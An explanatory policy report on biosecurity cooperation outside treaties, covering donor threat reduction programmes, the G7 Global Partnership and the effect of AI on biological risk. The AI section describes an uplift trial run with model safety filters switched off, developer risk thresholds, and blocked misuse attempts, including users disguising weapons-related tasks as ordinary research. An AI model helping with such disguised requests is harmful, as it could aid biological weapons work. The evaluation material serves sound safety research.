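# Informal and small-group biosecurity cooperation outside the treaties, and whether it can keep pace with AI

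## What is informal biosecurity cooperation, and how does AI change the risk?

Informal biosecurity cooperation is the work that governments, foundations and nongovernmental bodies do together against biological threats without a treaty requiring it. They pay for safer laboratories, train the people who track outbreaks, share warnings and write guidance on storing dangerous pathogens. Two large groupings coordinate much of this work. The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction has 31 members and funds projects against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The G8 group of industrial powers founded it in 2002, and the G7 has led it since Russia lost its place in the group in 2014. The Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA), begun in 2014, brings together about 70 countries that want to handle infectious disease better, whatever its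 origin. Individual donor states also run threat reduction programmes, which help consenting countries secure or remove weapons, materials and expertise. Private foundations pay for research, meetings and some preparatory work.

Biosafety is protection against the accidental release of pathogens, and biosecurity is protection against their theft or deliberate misuse. A single measure, such as a locked freezer, often serves both purposes.

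### The treaty and its gaps

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins as weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Close to 190 states belong to it. Whether an activity is banned depends on its purpose, so a government may keep a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. That makes compliance hard to judge from outside, and the treaty created no body to judge it. The treaty on chemical weapons has inspectors and an organisation of several hundred people in The Hague. The BWC has no inspectors, no standing panel of scientists to advise governments on what a new technology makes possible, and only a handful of staff in a support office in Geneva. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

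BWC members could repair these gaps, but they take decisions by consensus, so any participating state can block one. If 185 governments wanted a small panel of scientists to report each year on AI and biology and one government objected, there would be no panel. Drafters who expect an objection also tend to remove the contested sentence in advance. An attempt to add inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

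The consensus rule is defensible because it protects governments from being outvoted on their own security, and a disarmament treaty loses much of its value if it drives out a major military power. But the rule governs only what the members do as a body, and nothing in the BWC stops twenty of them from doing more among themselves.

### Small, informal, or both

The best-known case for acting in small numbers is *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy* by the journalist Moisés Naím. Naím proposed that negotiators invite only "the smallest possible number of countries" whose cooperation would make the greatest difference to a given problem. He called this the magic number, and found it by asking which countries account for most of the problem. For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gases. It was also 20 for trade, because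 the G20 made up 85 per cent of the world economy, and 21 for nuclear proliferation. Other countries could join later if they accepted the rules. Naím granted that those left out would call the method undemocratic, but he thought the stalemate in large negotiations was worse.

A minilateral grouping is a small set of states that cooperate on one problem without waiting for universal membership. Naím's version also requires that they be the right states for that problem. He named pandemics among the threats that large negotiations were failing to contain, and he counted the countries that account for most AIDS deaths, but he gave no "magic number" for new outbreaks or biological weapons. The right number is not obvious. A large group would make sense because a dangerous outbreak can start almost anywhere, but the companies that build the most capable AI models are concentrated in the United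 States and China, so a very small group could also make sense if it included both.

An arrangement's legal form is separate from its size. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2014) places international bodies along a spectrum of formality. Organisations at the formal end have a founding treaty and a permanent secretariat. Less formal bodies, such as the G7 and the G20, meet regularly and coordinate policy but lack a treaty, a secretariat, or both. In the rest of this report, an informal arrangement means cooperation that rests on political commitments, with no treaty and little or no permanent staff.

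The reasons governments choose informal cooperation affect whether it can cope with AI. According to Vabulas and Snidal, states choose an informal body over a formal one when they want flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. A minister can make a political commitment in an afternoon because no parliament has to ratify it, but the next minister can drop it just as quickly without breaking any law. Vabulas and Snidal also describe a situation that fits AI in biology rather well, in which states are unsure of each other's aims and of the facts, and use an informal body alongside formal ones as a low-risk place to settle on an approach. They can then carry out that approach themselves or through a formal organisation.

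Several groupings fit the definitions only in part. The GHSA is informal but not small, with about 70 countries, more than a third of the world's states. The Global Partnership is also informal, and its 31 members make it small compared with the BWC but larger than the groups Naím had in mind. A threat reduction programme may involve only two governments, but they often sign a binding agreement on access, taxes and liability before any equipment crosses the border, so it is small but not wholly informal. The Australia Group, in which about 40 governments align their export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons, has no treaty but still decides by consensus.

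That last case matters for any claim about speed, because a group without a treaty can still have vetoes, though it can choose who holds them. When someone reports that a small informal group moved quickly, it takes some work to find out whether its size, legal form or decision rule made the difference.

### Four things a grouping can do

The groupings also differ in what they do. They can pay for capacity, set shared standards, exchange information, or constrain their own members, and these tasks require very different things from the governments involved.

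Paying for capacity is the most visible form of cooperation. A donor buys diagnostic equipment for a laboratory abroad, trains the staff, or sends a lawyer to help draft a biosecurity law. Neither side has to stop doing anything it wants to do. Setting shared standards takes more argument than money. Members agree on what makes a laboratory secure, or what a company that makes synthetic DNA should ask a new customer, and each then decides whether to apply the standard. Governments are more reluctant to share information, because reporting a theft from their own laboratory, or a worrying result from tests of an AI model, reveals something embarrassing and possibly useful to an enemy.

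A grouping constrains its members when it can get a government to forbid something that its own companies, scientists or armed forces want to do, and has some way of noticing if the government fails to. Success at funding capacity is not evidence that a grouping can do this. Suppose a grouping has secured fifty laboratories in twenty countries, on time and within budget. It has shown that donors keep their promises and that recipients cooperate when they have to give up little. Now suppose it asks its richest member to make that member's AI companies hold back a profitable model. That member would bear the loss alone and share the benefit with everyone, so the grouping's success with laboratories would not help predict whether the member would agree.

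States take collective decisions in informal bodies without creating legal obligations or handing authority to the organisation, as Abbott and Biersteker (2024) explain in *Soft Pooling*. Such a decision can still become legally enforceable if each member writes it into national law, as members of the Australia Group do with export controls. Its legal force then comes from the national law and lasts as long as each government wants to keep that law.

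### Two kinds of AI, two kinds of worry

Two kinds of AI software affect biological risk. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, can explain a method, plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are specialised models that help scientists design genetic sequences or proteins with desired properties and choose which experiments to run. Researchers use both for vaccines, drugs and ordinary laboratory work.

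In June 2025 more than 50 specialists from universities, industry and government met in Washington to discuss what this means for security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports broad agreement among them that language models may allow more people to attempt something dangerous, while design tools may allow people who are already skilled to attempt something worse. The participants were less sure how quickly the risks might change. Some stressed that biology still depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily get from text, and on experiments that behave differently from one laboratory to the next.

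Participants also complained that the evidence arrives late. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The two kinds of software have also become less distinct since the meeting, because developers now test general-purpose models on sequence design too.

### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

The most careful public measurement of how far AI lowers the barrier is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, over 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the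 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Without being taught any methods, both groups had to work out how to do five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a virus common in gene therapy as the stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

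Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, it got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI modestly hindered people, to 2.62.

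This result is weak evidence for either alarm or reassurance. The two groups differed by only one participant on the main result. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate does make it unlikely that these models had a very large effect for these users, such as turning most beginners into competent virologists.

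The trial was easier than real life in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But it may also understate what AI can do. Four in ten of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. The trial also used models from mid-2025, plus a few newer ones that arrived before it ended, and by late 2026 these were several generations old.

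### What developers concluded about later models

Much of the public evidence on newer models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release that reports the results of its safety tests. Anthropic judges biological and chemical risk against two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the world-class specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing a new type of weapon.

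Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company describes the CB-1 judgement as conservative, because it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed that line and applies the stricter protections anyway. This conflicts less with the trial than it seems to, because Hong and colleagues found a small and uncertain effect on beginners, while Anthropic made a precautionary decision about much stronger models.

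The evidence on CB-2 is mostly expert opinion. Specialists who spent time with Mythos 5.1 typically said it could save an expert meaningful time in biology and fill gaps in neighbouring fields. None has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. They found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that take expertise to spot. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues suspect that the beginners in their study also missed errors, perhaps because they didn't know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

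Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, CB-1 but not CB-2, and reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of two planning exercises from its system card. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said that they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

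These figures deserve some caution because they record participants' impressions and graders' guesses. In the randomised trial, participants using AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them, although they did slightly better on most measures than those without AI. People can therefore misjudge how much a model helps them, and there is no reason to think they only underestimate it.

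Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what score would have crossed the line. He also doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. In an outside review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the decision depends heavily on exercises that need a lot of human labour. Another problem is that Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests itself and sells the model. It does bring in outside testers, though, and it publishes results that do not flatter its products, which allows outsiders to assess its decisions.

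### Who might misuse it, and how fast the models change

Tests measure what a model could help someone do, but there is less evidence about who is asking for help. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for research that could have supported biological weapons. One was a request for help with a grant application for work that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous (Ortutay, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, 2026). The company could not determine whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026). The people in these cases were scientists, so a trial of beginners provides little evidence about them.

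States are also a concern. In a post on its biology safeguards, Anthropic cites the 2026 US threat assessment, in which intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Nearly every state belongs to the BWC, so such a biological programme would almost certainly breach it. Anthropic argues that skilled users seeking such weapons know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that frontier models could speed their work.

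For now, the developer decides who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards on biology, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The company revisits its judgement with each release. It published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and the one for Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Governments that wanted to respond to the first system card had three weeks before the second appeared, and another seven before Mythos 5.2 was announced, while the members of the BWC normally hold their formal meeting once a year.

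## How do donor states' biological threat reduction programmes work?

The United States began the first large threat reduction programme in 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and it was unclear who would guard its weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wrote a law that let the Defense Department spend $400 million of its own budget on the problem. The early work dealt mostly with missiles, submarines and nuclear warheads.

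Biological threat reduction started later than work on other weapons and proved harder. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which breached the BWC, reportedly employed 30,000 to 40,000 specialists at up to 40 sites and could produce hundreds of tons of material a year, according to the National Research Council's *Security Context for the Biological Threat Reduction Program* (2007). Cutting up a missile visibly eliminates it, but a fermenter that grew anthrax can also grow a vaccine, and its operators keep their skills whatever happens to the building. Russia's drug industry was too weak to offer many of these specialists other work.

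### From weapons plants to disease surveillance

Donors therefore focused much of their early effort on former weapons scientists. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which has since moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, and a sister centre in Kyiv gave them grants for civilian research. The State Department managed the American side of both centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. In 1994 the Moscow centre began to support projects at Biopreparat, the organisation that ran many of the Soviet programme's laboratories and factories. American scientists worked on these projects alongside the Russians.

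Nobody knew how many scientists needed such work. The Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense* gives figures of 5,000 to 10,000 people with relevant skills, while the Moscow centre's first director, Glenn Schweitzer, put the number who posed a real risk at about 25,000. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States, said that only about 100 could make a biological weapon from start to finish. If Alibek was right, keeping those people in legitimate jobs would have removed a good part of the danger. That reasoning is weaker if AI models can give other people some of the same knowledge, a possibility developers now test for.

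The grants, together with money for safer laboratories, also gave US officials routine access to places that had once worked on weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. Other projects, which the Defense Department ran itself, secured pathogen collections and dismantled surplus weapons equipment. The National Research Council judged that by 2007 more than a dozen important Biopreparat sites were largely open and doing peaceful work. But the programme needed consent, so it could not enter the main laboratories of Russia's Ministry of Defence, at Sergiev Posad, Yekaterinburg and Kirov, which showed no interest in taking part.

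Access was usually easier in the other former Soviet states. Kazakhstan had inherited a large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, and smaller pathogen collections across the region were kept in run-down buildings that had lost many of their expert staff. Some local governments had not known these places existed. *Toward the Development of a Sustainable Scientific Research Culture in Azerbaijan (2011–2015)* describes how the US programme demolished former weapons plants and brought scattered collections together. The programme also built secure central laboratories in Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Kazakhstan and upgraded 39 others in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022).

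This work gradually turned into disease surveillance. Locks protect the samples a laboratory already has, but trained staff with the right tests can also detect and report an outbreak, deliberate or not. This made biological engagement, as officials came to call this branch of threat reduction, useful to countries that had never hosted a Soviet weapons site. It could also involve a significant share of a small country's scientists. In 2007 Georgia's deputy health minister told the National Research Council that 8 per cent of the country's biology researchers were taking part in the US programme.

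Extending the programme beyond the former Soviet Union took about five years because of delays in Congress, even though no foreign government had to vote on it. In the debate over the 2003 defence bill, the Senate voted to let the Pentagon spend up to $50 million elsewhere, but the House objected and the proposal failed. A year later Congress allowed the spending for short-term projects only, and it removed that restriction in the 2008 defence act. By 2013 the Defense Department was funding roughly as much work outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

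Work inside Russia wound down over the same period. The agreement that gave American contractors legal protection there expired in June 2013. By then Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and its officials did not want foreigners in sensitive military sites. In late 2014 Russia also refused further American help in securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

### A project in Laos, from request to upkeep

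Laos is a useful example of current work because the United States, Canada and the European Union have, between them, helped it with most of the stages of a typical project.

A project normally begins with a gap that the host government is willing to discuss. The gap may be in the law. In 2022, under an EU project on biosecurity in Southeast Asia, lawyers from VERTIC (2022), a nongovernmental organisation that helps states put treaties into national law, were comparing Lao legislation with the requirements of the BWC and of the International Health Regulations, the global rules on reporting outbreaks. They also looked at the rules on who may handle dangerous agents. The gap may instead be in how laboratories store samples. *The Importance and Challenges of Implementing and Maintaining Biorepositories*, which surveyed government veterinary laboratories in Thailand, Laos and Cambodia, describes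 weak control over access to high-risk materials as a common problem in the region.

The donor then signs an agreement and sets a budget. Global Affairs Canada's *Reinforced Investigation and Response to Emerging Viral Pathogens of Security Concern* sets out a project under which Canada committed C$3.04 million in February 2023 to the Institut Pasteur du Laos, a research institute in Vientiane. A companion agreement, *Investigation and Response to Emerging Viral Pathogens of Security Concern*, assigned another C$1.87 million to the Public Health Agency of Canada for the same work, which involves the country's National Microbiology Laboratory. Nearly two-fifths of the C$4.9 million therefore went to a Canadian public body. The Lao scientists were meant to learn from the Canadian ones, so that share was not necessarily wasted, but a headline figure for aid can overstate what reaches the host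 country.

The money was to pay for a biosafety office inside the institute and for training and mentoring Lao scientists. It was also to pay for an inventory of previously undiscovered animal viruses "of security concern", a database of animal viruses that might cause a pandemic, and published research on how such viruses cross between species.

A project that Canada and Britain fund in seven African countries shows how donors supply equipment. Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, runs the part that reads and compares the genomes of germs. It described this work in the same 2026 newsletter as the Global Partnership's *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences*. In May 2026 its staff installed a powerful computer and secure data storage at the national hygiene institute in Rabat, Morocco. The Moroccan institute's technicians connected the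 system to the local network and helped ensure reliable power and internet. Eight Moroccan scientists then practised on data from influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19. In Tunis, the team upgraded a similar system left by an earlier German project and trained five people. It left the software and course materials online so that both groups could keep using them.

Handover and upkeep are the last stage and get the least attention. The Lao agreement ran until 30 April 2026, according to the Global Affairs Canada grant record. After that, someone has to pay the biosafety office's staff, train their replacements and repair what breaks. Global Affairs Canada's public profile of the project lists neither any results so far nor who will be responsible for this work.

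Canada was one of many donors. The EU had funded training on laboratory safety in Laos and Thailand between 2012 and 2015, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) had sent a delegation to see what US training there had achieved. The Global Partnership's *Development partners bolster ASEAN's biosafety* (2025) reports that a Southeast Asian programme on biological threats brought more than 18 international partners to Vientiane in 2025. Each donor brings its own visits and paperwork for a small health ministry to handle, and one of the Global Partnership's jobs is to sort out such overlaps.

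### How the five main donors differ

| Donor | Who runs the work | What it rests on | An indication of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense Department, mainly through DTRA; the State Department has related programmes | The 1991 law and yearly defence acts, plus agreements with host states | About $228 million for biological work in the defence act for 2024 |
| United Kingdom | International Biological Security Programme, alongside the Counter Proliferation Fund | Government policy under the 2023 Biological Security Strategy | Over £5 million in 52 countries in the year to July 2026 |
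| Canada | Weapons Threat Reduction Program at Global Affairs Canada | A government spending programme, with an agreement for each project | C$4.9 million for the Lao project over about three years |
| Germany | Foreign ministry, working through the aid agency GIZ and public institutes | A government spending programme | One network covering five countries in the Sahel |
| European Union | European Commission, through its CBRN Centres of Excellence | EU regulations on spending abroad | Projects that cover several neighbouring countries at once |

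These entries can't be used to rank the programmes by size because they measure different things. The American figure is the amount Congress allowed for a full year, the British figure is the combined spending of two funds, and the Canadian figure covers a single project. The German and EU programmes are part of much larger foreign affairs budgets. Still, the American programme is clearly far bigger than the British one, which is why the US cuts since 2025 matter to everyone else.

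The make-up of the US programme has also changed. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon's total threat reduction budget, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological work, fell from $581.5 million in 2014 to $358.5 million in 2016, largely because projects in Russia ended. The total in the defence act for 2024 was about $351 million, nearly two-thirds of it for biology. More recently DTRA has described the purpose of threat reduction as keeping adversaries away from pathogens and expertise, and protecting sensitive data from hackers.

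Britain spreads £5 million across 52 countries, or about £100,000 each, which will pay for workshops and lawyers but not for a high-security laboratory. Small sums can still get results. With Canada, the United States and Italy, Britain funded a project to bring more African states into the BWC and help them write the laws it requires. By the time the project finished in 2026, three more states had joined and 18 had received legal help, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). Britain and Canada also pay for INTERPOL, the international police organisation, to train officers who might have to deal with a biological attack.

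Germany relies on its own scientific institutes. It has funded a network of laboratories in five Sahel countries (Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Mauritania and Niger). The Mérieux Foundation, a French charity, runs the network with the German armed forces' Institute of Microbiology, according to the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA, 2021). The European Union often works through other organisations. It relied on the World Health Organization (WHO) for its 2012–2015 training project, and the WHO worked with Thailand's health ministry.

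Each programme's legal basis affects how quickly it can change. Congress may have to pass a law before the United States can spend programme money on a new purpose, as in the long argument over work outside the former Soviet Union. A British or Canadian minister can start a small project with far fewer formalities.

### Objections from the host's side

The most damaging complaint about these programmes is that donors leave behind laboratories their hosts cannot afford to run. A high-containment laboratory needs continuous ventilation, regular filter testing by specialists, and spare parts that often come from abroad. These costs recur every year, but the donor's project ends after three or four years.

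*Reassessing Biological Threats*, which describes the US programme, calls sustainability "a central tenet": partner countries should end up with suitable buildings and people who know how to run them. In *Sustainable Laboratory Capacity Building After the 2014 Ebola Outbreak*, Ndjomou, Shearrer and colleagues (2021) describe a project in Guinea that tried to achieve this over several years by combining engineering work on the buildings with training in diagnosis, safety and quality control. They call it a success, but all of them worked for MRIGlobal, the American contractor on the project. A harder test would be whether the host government is still paying for the laboratory five years after the donor has left. Projects can improve their chances of lasting by asking less of the host country, as the German team did in Tunis when it upgraded an existing computer system. A biosafety office also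 costs much less to run than a sealed laboratory.

A second complaint is that the programmes put the donor's disease priorities ahead of the host country's. The Pentagon's biological programme exists partly to detect dangerous diseases that could affect American or allied forces, while a country with a small health budget may lose far more people to malaria or tuberculosis than to anthrax. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries*, Siengsanan-Lamont, Kamolsiripichaiporn and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in their account of US-funded work in Thailand that biosafety and biosecurity are unlikely to be a high local priority where veterinary services lack capacity.

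Supporters reply that most of the skills are the same for rare pathogens and common diseases. The five scientists in Tunis learned to find antibiotic resistance genes by practising on two bacteria that cause many hospital infections, because that was the country's priority. The US programme also gave Ukraine equipment and supplies for COVID-19. This argument is convincing for general equipment and training, but less so for a guarded store of rare pathogens, which does little for a clinic that has run out of malaria tests.

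The remaining objection is that better laboratories and better-trained staff could help somebody make a weapon. A National Research Council committee took this risk seriously in 2007, but answered that hostile groups could build up such skills without American help, and that long cooperation was the best way to spread good habits and notice bad intentions. It judged that the benefits outweighed the risk in the places where the programme had worked.

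That seems right for pathogens that a country already holds. They remain there whether or not donors help, and keeping them in a central store leaves fewer places to guard. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes one such store at Kazakhstan's reference laboratory. In May 2007, according to the US State Department, security systems that the US government had installed stopped an attempted theft from the pathogen collection of Indonesia's main animal health laboratory.

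The argument is weaker when a project looks for new pathogens. The Lao project was meant to find unknown animal viruses and list the ones that might cause a pandemic. Such a list could help doctors prepare, but it could also help someone choose which virus to make. The project's biosafety office can protect the samples but not a published paper. Stored samples are also a risk in wartime. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the WHO reportedly urged Ukrainian officials to destroy their pathogen samples in case shelling released them.

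### Russia's allegations about American laboratories

That invasion also brought the programmes their worst publicity. Russia and China had claimed for years that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, Georgia and Kazakhstan were military. In March 2022 Russia went further and accused Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons programme with American support.

US officials denied the allegation and pointed to budget requests and congressional hearings that had publicly described the work. DTRA replied that Ukraine owns and operates the laboratories and uses them to protect human and animal health. On 11 March the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The State Department assesses that Russia itself has an offensive biological weapons programme.

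In its *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* that June, the US Department of Defense replied that it had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites in Ukraine over two decades. It added, more awkwardly for Russia, that the country had sat on the Moscow science centre's governing board until 2014 and had repeatedly approved, and often joined, the same kind of research in other former Soviet states. Russia took its complaint to the other BWC members in September and then to the Security Council. In November the Council rejected its call for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

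Russia never produced good evidence for the charge. But the BWC has no inspectors who could visit the laboratories, so the matter ended in a vote and the accusation kept circulating. It is also easy to make the accusation sound plausible, because the work does involve dangerous germs and foreign money, and in the American case much of that money comes from a defence ministry.

By 2026 the claims had spread well beyond Ukraine. The Global Partnership study examined more than 200 news, broadcast and social media sources on eight African countries: the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Mauritania, Nigeria and South Africa. The same few stories recurred in local versions. In the most common one, Westerners were running secret biological laboratories, and in others they had invented outbreaks. Many began in Russian-language state and proxy media before others adapted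 them for African audiences.

Nigeria was the main target, followed by Kenya and South Africa. One story claimed that American or Ukrainian weapons programmes were moving to Nigeria, and another that mpox outbreaks there were fake. Such claims were comparatively rare in Mali and Libya, where Russian military or paramilitary forces are already present. The researchers think that Russia uses the stories where it is still trying to gain influence and has less need of them where it is established. This fits their earlier findings in eastern Europe, but the sample is only eight countries, and differences in the size of each country's media could explain some of the pattern. Counting stories also does not show how many people believed them. The Global Partnership has a stake in the result, since its members pay for many of the laboratories in question.

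One possible defence is to have civilian and African organisations do more of the work. The British and Canadian project that equipped Rabat and Tunis does this by working through the WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency. Yet in April 2026 the same project included military and security officials in its discussions of disease surveillance for the first time. This was sensible because armies help guard borders and move supplies in an outbreak, but it also gives real evidence to anyone who wants to call the project military. A health minister in Nigeria or Kenya now has to weigh that kind of accusation before accepting a foreign-funded laboratory, and the donor cannot go ahead if the minister refuses.

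## How does the G7's Global Partnership work?

The governments that pay for laboratories in Laos, Morocco and elsewhere compare their plans through the Global Partnership. It began as a way to share the cost of work the United States was already doing in the former Soviet Union.

### A $20 billion promise, mostly for Russia

In late 2001, after the September attacks and the anthrax letters, US officials took a proposal to Canada, which was about to chair the G8. They called it "10 + 10 over 10" because the United States would provide $10 billion and the other members another $10 billion over ten years. Trevor Smith, who manages Canada's work on biological and chemical threats, recalls in The Trench's *Response is failure in the primary mission of preventing CBW* (2024) that the deal was not agreed until the summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2002. Russia belonged to the G8, and the other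 members were asking it to let foreigners into some of its most secure sites.

In their founding statement, the leaders of the G8 (2002) committed to "raise up to $20 billion" over ten years, with each country paying according to its means. Members seem to have kept the promise. *The Global Partnership on WMD*, a 2013 Arms Control Association paper by Alan Heyes, a former manager of British threat reduction work, puts the pledges at about $20 billion, half of them American, and the spending at around $22 billion. Heyes took the spending figure from an interview with a US official. The G8's rules let members count all the money they released after the summit for projects they had started or enlarged under the initiative, so it is hard to tell how much of the $22 billion was extra.

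The leaders named four priorities: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling old nuclear submarines, disposing of material for nuclear bombs, and finding work for former weapons scientists. Members helped Russia destroy 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and dismantle 192 submarines, and they paid to retrain roughly 90,000 scientists from all the weapons programmes in Russia and its neighbours. Smith concedes that the submarines were more of an environmental problem than a weapons one, but including them helped secure Russia's agreement. Heyes, who led an evaluation of the Partnership in 2011, thought that too much of the money had gone to Russian projects with little bearing on the most pressing dangers.

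Biological weapons received much less attention. The G8's founding principles called on countries to keep as few dangerous pathogens as possible, and members did some biological work in those years. But Russia did not want the Partnership to deal with biological weapons on its territory, just as its defence ministry had kept American threat reduction teams out of its main laboratories.

### Beyond Russia, and then without it

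The Partnership dates its worldwide mission to 2008, but by Smith's account, members started to look towards Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East only around 2010, when Canada again chaired the group and members made biological security a priority. Russia agreed to this on the understanding that none of the work would take place in Russia. In 2011, at their summit in Deauville, France, the G8 leaders extended the Partnership's mandate with no end date.

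The new work took time to build up. Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, a project description by the London research institute, says biosecurity rose on the agenda in 2014, four years after the decision that Smith describes. Heyes had warned of a similar delay. Even in Russia, where members ran a few very expensive projects under one legal system, some had needed three or four years to set up their programmes. Now they faced many small projects in many countries, and many members had neither the managers nor the technical experts to run projects alone. He expected those members to contribute money to larger programmes led by others, as several had done in Russia.

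When the other G8 members expelled Russia over Crimea in 2014, it also lost its place in the Partnership. Smith suggests that this was less of a shock because members had finished much of their work in Russia and Moscow had been withdrawing from the rest for years. *Global Partnership States Commit to Biosecurity Actions* (Davenport, 2022) reports that, in a declaration at a Berlin meeting in October 2022, members accused Russia by name of spreading disinformation about peaceful biological research. Russia would presumably have blocked that accusation if it had still been a member. The declaration also supported creating a regular review of new science under the BWC, but that decision belonged to the BWC's own members, which include Russia.

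By 2013, the Partnership's projects had received money from 22 countries, the EU and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nongovernmental organisation. The Partnership had 31 members by 2022 (30 countries and the EU) and still had 31 in November 2026. Other members have paid for laboratories in Georgia, which is itself a member, so the division between donors and recipients is not strict.

### Thirty-one budgets and no common fund

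Members of the Partnership keep their own budgets, choose their own projects and make their own agreements with host governments. Smith told The Trench that it is not "a single pot of money". By contrast, he explained, when countries support the organisation that polices the chemical weapons treaty, they pay into a trust fund and the organisation's staff spend the money. One senior official told Heyes that, strictly speaking, there are no partnership projects, only national and international projects that members declare to one another.

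The country that chairs the G7 leads the Partnership that year and sets its priorities. Twice a year, officials and the organisations that carry out projects meet as the Global Partnership Working Group. The November 2025 session in Vancouver ran for four days, according to CRDF Global (2025), an American nonprofit that runs projects for donors. Much of the detailed discussion takes place in four sub-groups. Three deal with biological, chemical, and nuclear and radiological security, and the fourth deals with problems that affect all three areas, such as trafficking.

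Members agree on lists of aims for this work, which they call deliverables. Despite the name, the biological deliverables, at least as the Partnership summarises them in public, are broad goals without funding amounts or deadlines. They describe the kinds of project that would fit, and each donor chooses which to fund.

Members then try to pair needs with support, a process they call matchmaking. A government or an international organisation describes a project, and members offer funds or expertise. They can do this at the meetings or through the portal, a secure Global Partnership website where they also exchange sensitive information. Once a year the Partnership publishes the Programming Annex, a list of what its members are funding.

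Heyes reported that the Partnership, like the BWC, takes its decisions by consensus, and that members needed time to reconcile their different priorities. But consensus constrains the Partnership less than the BWC because so little of its work depends on collective decisions. A member can block a declaration, but it can't stop Canada from paying for a biosafety office in Laos if the Lao government wants one. Canada had this freedom in mind when it called the Partnership "flexible by design" in the Global Partnership's *A message from Canada as incoming GP president for 2025*.

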